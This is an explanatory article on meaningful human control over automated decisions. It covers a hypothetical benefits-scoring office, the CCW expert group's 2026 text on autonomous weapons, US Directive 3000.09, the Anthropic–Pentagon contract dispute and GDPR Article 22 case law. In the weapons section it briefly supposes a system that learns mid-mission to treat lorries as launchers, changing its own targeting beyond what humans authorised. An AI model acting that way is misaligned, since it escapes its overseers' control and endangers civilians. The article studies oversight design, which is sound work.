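# Meaningful human control over automated decisions in treaties and public administration, and how formal objections are recorded and overruled

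## What human control and formal objection mean

Meaningful human control is control by a person who has the information, time, competence and authority to change what an automated system does. Governments and international bodies ask for it, in varying words, when software selects military targets, refuses benefits or flags citizens for investigation. A formal objection is a dissent lodged through a procedure that requires an institution to record it and, usually, to answer it. The two subjects are connected when people disagree about how much control a planned system leaves to humans, and someone with authority must decide whether to proceed.

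An invented benefits office can illustrate these terms. Its software compares each claim with tax and employer records, scores it from 0 to 100, and flags it if the score is above a cut-off. An officer looks at each flagged claim and either clears it or opens an investigation. The office withholds payment during an investigation.

### What counts as an automated decision system

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a target, or that produces the score or flag on which the decision rests. Canadian federal rules are about as broad. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only show an officer a score, even if the officer makes the final decision, and it lists "launching an investigation into an individual's conduct" among the decisions covered. The test is whether the software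 replaces or assists human judgement, and hand-written rules count as much as a neural network. A program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age falls outside the directive. The benefits office's program would fall inside it, even though an officer opens every investigation, because someone had to judge which mismatches look suspicious and how many points each is worth.

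The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own data protection authority, is more reluctant to broaden the term. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) does not class recommendation tools as automated decision-making systems, but asks organisations to presume that decisions are automated wherever staff rely heavily on the recommendations. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but in practice frequently followed the score. For the benefits office, the two approaches lead to much the same conclusion, that the officer's involvement doesn't by itself settle whether there is human control.

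### Where the person stands

Writers usually describe a person's position relative to a loop, the system's operating cycle. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) collects the usual terms. A person *in the loop* takes part in the cycle, so no investigation opens until an officer has read the flag and agreed. A person *on the loop* supervises and steps in when necessary, so investigations would open automatically while an officer monitored them and could halt one or all of them. With people *out of the loop*, the software runs without human input. Someone still chose the data, the score and the cut-off, and a person in that higher-level role is called a *human in command*.

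According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in-the-loop control is the strongest and slowest form, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions to review. People who exercise control from further away can handle more decisions, but they notice harm to individuals late. The EDPS is similarly concerned that when offices review only a sample of past decisions, the harm may already have happened and errors outside the sample may go unnoticed.

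So the person's position is a poor guide to how much control they have. An officer in the loop who faces 400 flags a day and cannot open the claimant's file may have less control than a supervisor who can switch the program off. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of control while weakening the reality. Under such conditions, according to the paper, a recorded human review may be little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a harmful course.

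### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from an argument about British drones. In March 2013 a UK defence minister told parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described firing based on a drone's own sensors, with no further human authority, as only a small technical step from existing practice. According to the note, this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

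Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by a British campaign group on weapons law, set the two statements side by side and asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The group wanted the word "meaningful" because even a fully autonomous weapon has a human who set some parameters of its mission, so "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. Article 36 listed three requirements but did not claim that the list was complete. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason the system suggested a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A human has to start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. A later briefing by Article 36 (2015) said that, at a minimum, control has to be more than a person pressing a button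 when a computer instructs them to.

Diplomats adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" within a year. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining it, but says that "human control" alone was older (a group of experts had used it in Berlin in 2010, and the US Department of Defense in 2012). The report also notes that people had begun to drop the ending "over individual attacks", which leaves open whether the human controls the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. This matters because some people hold that a designer exercises enough control by building a weapon that behaves reliably and predictably, even if nobody approves each attack. Others think the phrase was meant to rule this out.

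A tighter definition also has drawbacks. UNIDIR reports the analyst Paul Scharre's observation that many existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014. UNIDIR also suggests that a precise definition may not be necessary, since the law of war already uses undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". An undefined term may be enough for a treaty, but it gives little help to someone who has to decide what appears on an officer's screen.

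Article 36's list applies quite well to the benefits office. The officer needs to know why the software flagged a claim, an investigation should begin only when she acts, and she and her managers should answer for the result. The word "individual" applies too. An officer who approves 200 flags with one click has performed a positive action, but that action doesn't involve looking at any particular claimant. Veluwenkamp (2022) notes in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the term "meaningful human control" has spread from weapons to many other contexts, and that such control is meant to avoid "responsibility gaps", situations in which no moral agent is responsible for what a system did.

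### Tracking and tracing

The most influential attempt to say what meaningful human control requires is a philosophical paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It builds on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a potent drug fails the first test, and someone acting after brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt the two tests into two necessary conditions for control.

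They call the first condition *tracking*, a word they take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be some fact that matters, say that a claimant has hidden income. A system tracks P if two conditionals hold:

- if P were true, the system would indicate P;
- if P were false, the system would not indicate P.

The "were" matters because a good record on past cases is not enough. The system also has to respond correctly when circumstances differ. Their example is an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but someone later noticed that it relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf.

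The benefits office's program could also rely on a misleading cue, like the snow. If the developers trained the score on past investigations, and those mostly pursued seasonal workers, the program might detect irregular income instead of hidden income. It would then flag a fruit picker who declared everything and miss an office worker with a concealed second job.

The condition also requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, as well as to facts. If parliament decides that small discrepancies no longer justify withholding someone's rent money, the flags should change. If nobody can change them, the system fails to track parliament's reasons even though it reads every record correctly. The condition doesn't require perfection, and systems that work with probabilities can meet it, but someone has to set a threshold for responsiveness.

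Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the reasons to come from designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of the officer, provided that they are human and relevant. Deciding whose reasons are relevant is a moral and political choice, so two people can accept the definition and still disagree about whether a given system meets it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly but fail to track distal ones. In the benefits office, the system could apply every change the manager makes to the cut-off but no longer serve the benefit's purpose.

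The second condition, *tracing*, requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who was incapable at the moment of the crash but is responsible for it because they chose to drink.

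Tracing is demanding because one person must meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take the moral decisions, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. All of them behave in a fairly ordinary way, yet none satisfies the condition. The same can happen in the benefits office. The supplier's data scientist knows that the score is unreliable for seasonal workers and assumes that officers will correct it. The head of the office signs for the system but believes that a score of 90 means near-certain fraud. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a more obvious failure of tracing, in which the organisation names a manager as responsible who neither understands the system nor can change it.

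A system can be under full human control and still be used wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, and is culpable because of that control. A minister who ordered a very low cut-off to frighten people out of claiming would be in the same position. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports a stricter view, on which a system that responds only to whatever happens to motivate its principal is not under meaningful control in the full sense, because it must respond to reasons that actually justify the action. An objection to the minister's purpose is separate from an objection about control on the first view, but is also an objection about control on the stricter one. A procedure for objections should probably accept both kinds without making the objector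 choose between the views.

### Comment, formal objection and veto

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also give people who use a system a duty to check, before relying on it, whether it will let them do what they ought to do. A pilot, for example, has to check the cockpit's automation in this way, and designers must not make that check unduly difficult. Sometimes a user will find that the system does not pass and object, and what happens next depends on that user's standing.

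These are working definitions, not legal terms. A *comment* is a view that nobody has to record or answer, such as an officer's remark in a meeting that the pilot run flagged a lot of fruit pickers. A *formal objection* goes through a set procedure. For example, the office's data protection officer, the independent adviser whom public bodies must appoint under the GDPR, might write in the system's impact assessment that the score penalises seasonal workers and that officers will lack the time to correct it. The content may be the same as that of the remark, but the office has to keep the objection on file. A *veto* stops the project by itself, and nobody in the procedure can overrule it.

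A formal objection has more force in some bodies than in others. Parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopt texts by consensus, so any participant can veto a text by formally objecting. An objection inside an office usually doesn't have that effect. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a documented procedure for disagreements between human overseers, or between a human and a high-confidence system, with a tie-breaker and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. It also recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets an operator who suspects a systemic fault halt the entire system without risk of reprisal. This authority is close to a veto while the halt lasts, though the checklist doesn't specify who may restart the system.

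### Four fates of an objection

Once the data protection officer has objected, one of four things can happen.

| Fate | In the benefits office | What a later reader finds on file |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained | The office changes the score or hires more officers before launch, or drops the system | The objection and the change that followed |
| Overruled with reasons | The head of the office launches anyway and writes down why | The objection, who decided, and reasons that someone can check |
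| Noted without an answer | The minutes mention "concerns" and the launch goes ahead | The objection, and no sign that anyone weighed it |
| Never recorded | The project manager leaves the objection out of the file | Nothing |

An office can sustain only part of an objection. If it fixes the score for seasonal workers but leaves the staffing unchanged, it must still answer the objection about staffing.

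The head of the office can properly overrule the data protection officer, who may be wrong, or may be right about a drawback that the head is entitled to accept. Written reasons are valuable because whoever gives them commits to a claim. If the head replies that officers will have enough time for each flag, an auditor can later measure how much time they have. If the office merely notes the objection, the system still goes ahead, but there is no claim to test and perhaps no identifiable person who decided.

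Unrecorded objections also make it harder to learn from past cases. Inquiries and courts work largely from documents, so the known cases over-represent those in which some written record survived. They are therefore poor evidence of how often dissent leaves no record.

### Why dissent has to come early

The benefits office makes decisions that limit its officers' control before it processes any claims. Suppose it has 20 officers, each with 120 hours a month to review flagged claims. If the cut-off for flagging produces 6,000 flags a month, officers have an average of 24 minutes for each one. If it produces 24,000, they have six. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore also sets the review time, perhaps without noticing. An officer may be free to overrule any flag, but she can't give herself more time to review it. The office also decides in advance what the screen shows and whether payment stops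 when a claim is flagged or only after a review.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and of interfaces second. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Before a system goes on the market or into service, providers must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the user organisation to carry out. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete and publish an impact assessment before a system goes into production. These are the natural points to lodge an objection, because the people in charge can still change the design.

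The EDPS says in its 2026 checklist that a system is deficient in design if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes, and that it should not go into production until someone has dealt with the risks. The EDPS thus rejects a common reply to early objections, that the human reviewer will catch the errors. It had earlier described what can happen when providers rely on reviewers in this way, in the case of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. The providers assumed that oncologists would spot bad recommendations, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge them.

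An early deadline for objections would miss faults that show up only in use. The Government of Canada therefore requires departments to review the assessment on a schedule, and again when the system's functionality or scope changes. An officer who discovers the fault affecting the fruit pickers in month three then has a second chance to object, although by then the office has already withheld some of the pickers' payments.

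## How the requirement is worded for weapons

A benefits office can correct a faulty score, even if some claimants have already lost money, but a missile strike cannot be corrected, so states argue mainly about what they must promise before they use an autonomous weapon. There are three competing formulas for this promise, and the elements that the CCW's expert group adopted in September 2026 do not exactly match any of them.

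### What each formula commits a state to

Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) proposes a treaty to prohibit weapons that select and engage targets without such control, as well as autonomous weapons that target people. States would have to keep all other autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. Using a weapon without that control would therefore be illegal, even if it were used only against tanks.

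By late 2025 the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) was working with a different phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under its working draft of 18 December, *Rolling text* (2025), states need such control to ensure that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law, in particular international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. IHL requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. So a state must exercise as much control as lawful use requires in the circumstances, which may be little against missiles over open sea and a good deal against vehicles in a city.

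US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase omits the word "control", and the directive sets no minimum level of judgment. A commander may exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that may then select targets she never sees.

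All three formulas rest on an undefined adjective. They differ more in the consequences of inadequate control. The campaigners' formula makes the weapon illegal. The December formula matters mainly when the lack of control would also lead to a breach of international law. Under the US formula, the designers have breached a department policy.

The word "meaningful" does not appear in the December draft. Some groups had noticed its disappearance. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event at the final session whose title included 'the Retreat from "Meaningful"'.

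### Which weapons paragraph 25 covers

The text went through several versions in nine months: the December draft, a rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, suggestions from the chair in August, a revised draft report of 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The control measures moved from paragraph 36 in July to 38 in August, 37 on 3 September and back to 36 in the final report, so anyone quoting a delegate on "paragraph 36" has to check the date of the remark.

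Paragraph 25 describes the weapons that the elements cover. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript that the UN does not treat as an official record, includes the wording before delegates on 31 August. That wording covered weapons joined to "functionally integrated technological components", provided the combination can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Italy and France stressed that the system must perform all these functions itself. If a human selects the target, the weapon falls outside the paragraph, though international humanitarian law still applies to it.

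The United States wanted the paragraph to mention lethal force. France disagreed, arguing that IHL does not define lethality and that the paragraph should also cover weapons that only damage objects. The December draft already matched the French position, and at the end the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described the corresponding sub-paragraph as based on a system's effects.

On 4 September, In den Bosch recorded two further understandings, according to a United Nations transcript of the meeting. The words "is capable of" apply to the whole description, so neither a system's purpose nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. A gun with an automatic mode is therefore covered even if its makers meant crews to fire it by hand.

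He also said that the description covers a system if people give it only a class of targets, or their characteristics, and the system identifies which objects fit. It does not cover a system if the people who plan or carry out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation they have identified. The remaining elements apply only to systems that the description covers.

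### Prohibitions and control measures

The December draft prohibited three things:

- using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with IHL;
- using them if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in attack as IHL requires;
- making civilians or civilian objects the target of an attack by them.

The prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34 of the July draft largely restate existing law. The ban on unpredictable effects probably matters most for machine learning, since a commander who cannot tell what a system will treat as a tank can hardly limit what it will do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for international humanitarian law, put particular weight on this ban. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) places it in paragraph 32.

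Paragraph 36 of the July draft listed measures for applying human judgement and control. Bonnie Docherty described four of them to the group on 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In den Bosch later told states that the adopted elements specify how people exercise control, with "relevant measures", but he did not list them. The details below therefore come from the July draft and the December draft before it.

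A responsible chain of command oversees the weapon, so that a human can assess whether its use meets legal obligations and ethical considerations. The December draft tied the legal assessment to the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

**Operational limits.** States restrict the scale of an operation, the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements. Much of this was not new, because the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had already called for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

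Only a human may change the weapon's target and mission parameters. The December draft applied the rule to "significant" changes and expressly included those made through real-time machine learning. A system that learned during a mission to treat lorries as launchers would breach this rule.

**Deactivation.** People must be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The December draft joined timely deactivation and self-destruct mechanisms with "and/or", so a state could comply with a weapon that nobody can recall if it disables itself.

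These measures limit what the weapon may do after activation, and much of the human control lies in setting those limits well. They do not require a person to approve each target or specify how much time a person needs to make a judgment. Elsewhere, the December draft addressed the operator's position by calling on states to provide understandable interfaces and training, and to take steps against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

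### What changed between December and September

The table's July column follows descriptions by the ICRC and Human Rights Watch. The adopted column draws on statements by the chair and Türkiye and on Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

| Matter | December 2025 | July 2026 draft | Adopted, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" |
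| Law that control serves | International law, in particular IHL | Applicable international law, in particular IHL | "International law applicable in armed conflict" (chair); only IHL (Human Rights Watch) |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | A human assesses ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Included | Removed |
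| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Absent | Required in paragraph 39(c) | Removed; people must be able to understand use and anticipated effects |
| Mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | Only a human can change them | Covered by paragraph 36(d) |

The new word order in the formula is deliberate. The United Kingdom supported "control and human judgment" because only humans exercise judgement, while states control their systems through measures they put in place. Docherty wanted "human" attached to both nouns, because otherwise a state could argue that a geofence programmed months earlier is the control and that human judgement enters somewhere else. The African group preferred that human judgement come before control and inform it.

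*Human Rights Watch* names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later, Austria complained that "a few delegations" had brought changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Because the group works by consensus, a few states could obtain such changes against a large majority. Neither account attributes each deletion to a particular state, but the transcripts include some of the reasoning.

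The requirement of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability was absent from the December draft but appeared in the July draft. Mexico welcomed it on 2 September, according to the United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026), and wanted tests in conditions as unpredictable as real combat. The next morning, in den Bosch explained that some delegations did not regard these terms as agreed terms of IHL, or as having a shared meaning. A United Nations transcript of the session shows that he had kept them and added clarifications. They must have been removed in the last day and a half. On this point, the adopted text is therefore weaker than the July draft but not clearly weaker than the December draft, which also asked only that people understand a system's capabilities, limits and effects.

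Türkiye had objected to the broad reference to international law because IHL governs the conduct of hostilities. Docherty had welcomed the same reference because it also covers human rights law. The chair's phrase for the adopted version, "international law applicable in armed conflict", may be broader than Human Rights Watch's description of it, because states' human rights obligations do not simply lapse in war.

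The chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed one paragraph on 3 September. Austria described it as dealing with manufacturing and other issues, which matches a December provision under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" risked weakening existing duties. In den Bosch left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but did not block the text over it.

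### The arguments behind the positions

The *ICRC* accepted the July draft as a sufficient basis for negotiations but wanted two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of breaking IHL, because a soldier may be wounded or trying to surrender. It also expects the weapons to spread to armed groups and to policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort.

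The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus becomes a lawful target when it carries troops and stops being one when they get off. The December draft contained a narrower limit of this kind, to "military objects" within a defined perimeter, but it was gone by July. Nothing in the chair's summary of the adopted elements suggests that the ICRC obtained either addition.

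The case for a ban on targeting people is strongest for weapons that cannot recognise surrender. Opponents of a ban can reply that IHL already prohibits attacking people who surrender and allows attacking enemy soldiers who are still fighting. The two sides then disagree partly about whether anyone could show, before use, that a machine reliably distinguishes soldiers who are surrendering from those who are still fighting. Deleting the references to reliability makes that question harder to settle through the CCW text.

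Russia accepts that human control helps secure compliance with IHL but wants states to decide on its specific forms and methods. It sees no convincing case for additional prohibitions and expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm from fighting. Leaving the forms open has some merit, since a ship's missile defence and a drone that searches for vehicles need different controls. But if each state may also decide what suffices, another state has little basis for saying control is absent. A list like the one in paragraph 36 allows for different systems and still gives other states something to check.

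On 3 September, the United States said that the revised draft dealt well with the structure of prohibitions and regulations, but that the main remaining work was legal accuracy. It wanted legal principles stated correctly and nothing else presented as a legal principle. It had long treated the matter as one of applying IHL. *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a US statement to the group, asks when a decision-maker may rely on a machine's assessment that something is a military objective. The question also arises under a requirement of human control, because someone who cannot justify relying on the machine has little control over whom it hits.

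Türkiye went further, stating that references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of use. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains many of the detailed rules on attacks and requires legal reviews of new weapons. It feared that "must" in a consensus text would later be taken as evidence of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined. That is a reasonable concern for a state that has chosen not to join a treaty. Its position also lets it accept the whole list of control measures without conceding any new duty.

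If existing law is enough, the elements are useful in practice because they translate it for designers and commanders. IHL has no rule on how many engagements a machine may carry out before someone looks again. An instruction to set such a limit is useful even if states choose the number themselves, though states that wanted new law can reasonably call it too little. In November 2026, the CCW's review conference will consider the elements and what to do next.

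### Directive 3000.09, its senior review and its waiver

The United States regulates its own forces through Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that binds the Department of Defense. Because the directive is not a statute, the department can amend it without asking Congress. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026) still cites the version of 25 January 2023.

Besides the rule on human judgement, the directive requires realistic testing. It also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions or, if they cannot, to stop or get further input from an operator. These requirements resemble the operational limits in paragraph 36. The national practice that American negotiators were defending therefore had limits, even though they resisted parts of the international text.

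An autonomous weapon that the directive does not exempt needs approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgement and that the testing plans are adequate. The first review comes early enough for an objector to change the design.

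The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The rule on human judgement still applies after a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to confirm that it has been followed. The department is most likely to claim urgency during a war, when it is also likely to field new weapons fastest.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks and select only equipment as targets.

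### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, a contract dispute raised the question of whether a supplier may insist on more human control than the state's own rules require. Anthropic barred the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused in February, arguing that current models were not reliable enough to select and engage targets without humans.

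President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco granted the company a preliminary injunction. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation made under a different statute. Both rulings were interim and left the lawfulness of the designations open, and later decisions in either court may have superseded them.

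The Pentagon's position is similar to the American one in Geneva, that existing law sets the limit. A democratic argument for it is that a private company has no mandate to decide how a country defends itself. But the wording "any lawful purpose" would not have bound the Pentagon to Directive 3000.09 as it stood, since the department can waive the directive's review or rewrite the policy. Anthropic's contractual bar would still have applied after such a change.

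### An air-defence gun and a drone swarm

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. A gun defends a crewed base against 40 attack drones approaching at 50 metres per second. Its radar detects them 6 kilometres away, 120 seconds before they arrive. An operator needs 8 seconds to check each radar track and approve fire, so she can approve 15 interceptions in that time. The other 25 drones get through unless the gun may fire without her approval.

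Under "context-appropriate human judgement and control", read with the July measures, the commander doesn't need a human to approve each engagement. He authorises the gun to engage small uncrewed aircraft within 6 kilometres, for 20 minutes and at most 60 times. He also needs grounds for believing that it won't mistake a rescue helicopter for a drone. If 80 drones come, the gun has to stop after 60 engagements until a human raises the limit. If jamming cuts the operator's link, the gun may, on Türkiye's reading, continue within the parameters that a human has already authorised. Under the "and/or" in the December draft, automatic shutdown after 20 minutes would satisfy the deactivation measure, even if the operator wanted to stop the gun after five minutes and could not.

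The US formula, "appropriate levels of human judgment", leads to nearly the same result as the July measures. The commander judges the threat, sets the area and the time, and keeps an operator watching. The gun is exempt from the senior review because it defends a crewed base against a massed attack and fires only at equipment. The two differ in who has to justify the numbers. The July measures make the limit on engagements something a reviewer can look for, while the US formula leaves more open how that limit figures in the commander's judgment.

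Now the commander wants the gun to fire automatically at the crews launching the drones. The targets are people, so the exemption no longer applies. The Pentagon would need the senior review or a waiver before the directive could allow the new use. The July draft would require a human to make the change and someone to assess its legality, but it contained no general ban on targeting people. The ICRC's proposed addition and the campaigners' treaty would both prohibit the new use outright.

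The operator's instructions can also change which rules apply to the same gun. If she sets it to engage any drone in the sector, the gun selects from a class of targets, and paragraph 25 applies. If she instead marks the formation of forty drones on her screen, she has probably determined a "specific group of targets", so paragraph 25 does not apply. Only existing IHL then governs the gun's use, even if it fires the same forty shots in the same two minutes.

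## How the requirement is worded for administrative decisions

Under laws on administrative decisions, the required human involvement mostly comes after the software produces its output and before that output affects a person. The commander of an air-defence gun, by contrast, can exercise much of the required control before the first shot, by limiting the area, the time and the number of engagements.

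Data protection law restricts decisions that organisations take without meaningful human involvement. The EU's AI Act obliges the people who build and run a system to make oversight possible, whether or not anyone approves each decision. Both can apply to the same benefits claim. An office can avoid the data protection restriction by adding a human reviewer, which gives it a reason to add one who does very little. It can't avoid the AI Act that way, but it could meet most of the Act's duties even if its officers never overruled the software.

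### GDPR Article 22

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the restriction on solely automated decisions to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive of 1995 made this a general right. Since 2018, that right has been in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

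Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of covered decisions include the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

If Article 22 of the GDPR is only a right that people have to invoke, an office may automate everything and wait for complaints. If it is a prohibition, the office needs an exception before it starts. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in guidelines of 2017, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) agreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that Article 22 lays down a prohibition in principle, which can be infringed even if nobody complains.

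An organisation may take a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office can rarely rely on contract or consent, since its relationship with claimants isn't contractual and someone who needs the money for rent can hardly refuse consent freely, so in practice it needs a law that authorises the decision. Decisions that use special categories of data, such as health data or ethnicity, also require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

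The article protects people less clearly when a law authorises the automation, which is the exception public bodies use. Article 22(3) guarantees the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but only in cases of contract or consent. When a law authorises the automation, the article requires only "suitable measures". The CJEU relied on the GDPR's preamble to close much of this gap, holding that the authorising law must provide at least the same three rights, along with sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination.

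The GDPR doesn't define "solely". Read literally, the word would let an office avoid the prohibition by having a clerk press a key. The 2017 guidelines therefore require meaningful human involvement and exclude "a token review", according to Rijo. Much of Article 22's practical force thus comes from guidance, and the outcome of most disputes about a particular office depends on what its reviewers actually do.

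### When a score counts as the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, had supplied negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and the administrative court that heard her appeal asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

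The CJEU considered three conditions for Article 22 to apply. First, there must be a decision, a word the court read broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed because a computer had produced the score. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. On the third condition, the court relied on the German court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Where the recipient "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

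The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision, the bank, not SCHUFA, would owe OQ the fuller explanation that the GDPR requires for such decisions. The bank generally couldn't give that explanation because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

When a public body buys scores, the organisation that produces them needs its own exception, so a law that only permits offices to use scores may not be enough. The German court had raised this doubt about Germany's legislation, which regulated the use of credit scores but not their production.

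It remains unclear how much reliance on a score counts as "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the court resolved the point by relying on the German court's description. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but the judgment does not settle whether the same applies to an office that follows it in 80 per cent of cases.

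The judgment is also harder to apply to a score that an office calculates for itself. The case involved three parties, and the court's concern about the gap depended on the score and the refusal coming from different organisations. A benefits office with its own software produces the score and makes the decision, so a claimant can challenge the decision and demand the explanation from the office. The question is then, again, whether the officer's involvement was meaningful. If she follows the score almost every time, the office will probably lose on that question too.

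A later CJEU ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, deals with the kind of secrecy OQ faced. According to Rijo, organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. If they believe an explanation would reveal a trade secret, they must put that claim to the competent authority or court instead of refusing to explain.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under Article 22 and the GDPR's information duties, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published by the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities. Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers with low ratings. Uber says it ended both practices years ago, considers the fine disproportionate and will appeal, according to Nairametrics' *Uber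 hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The suspensions are the closer parallel to a benefits office, which may stop a payment temporarily while it investigates. If the decision survives the appeal, it will be harder to argue that such a hold is too provisional to fall under Article 22.

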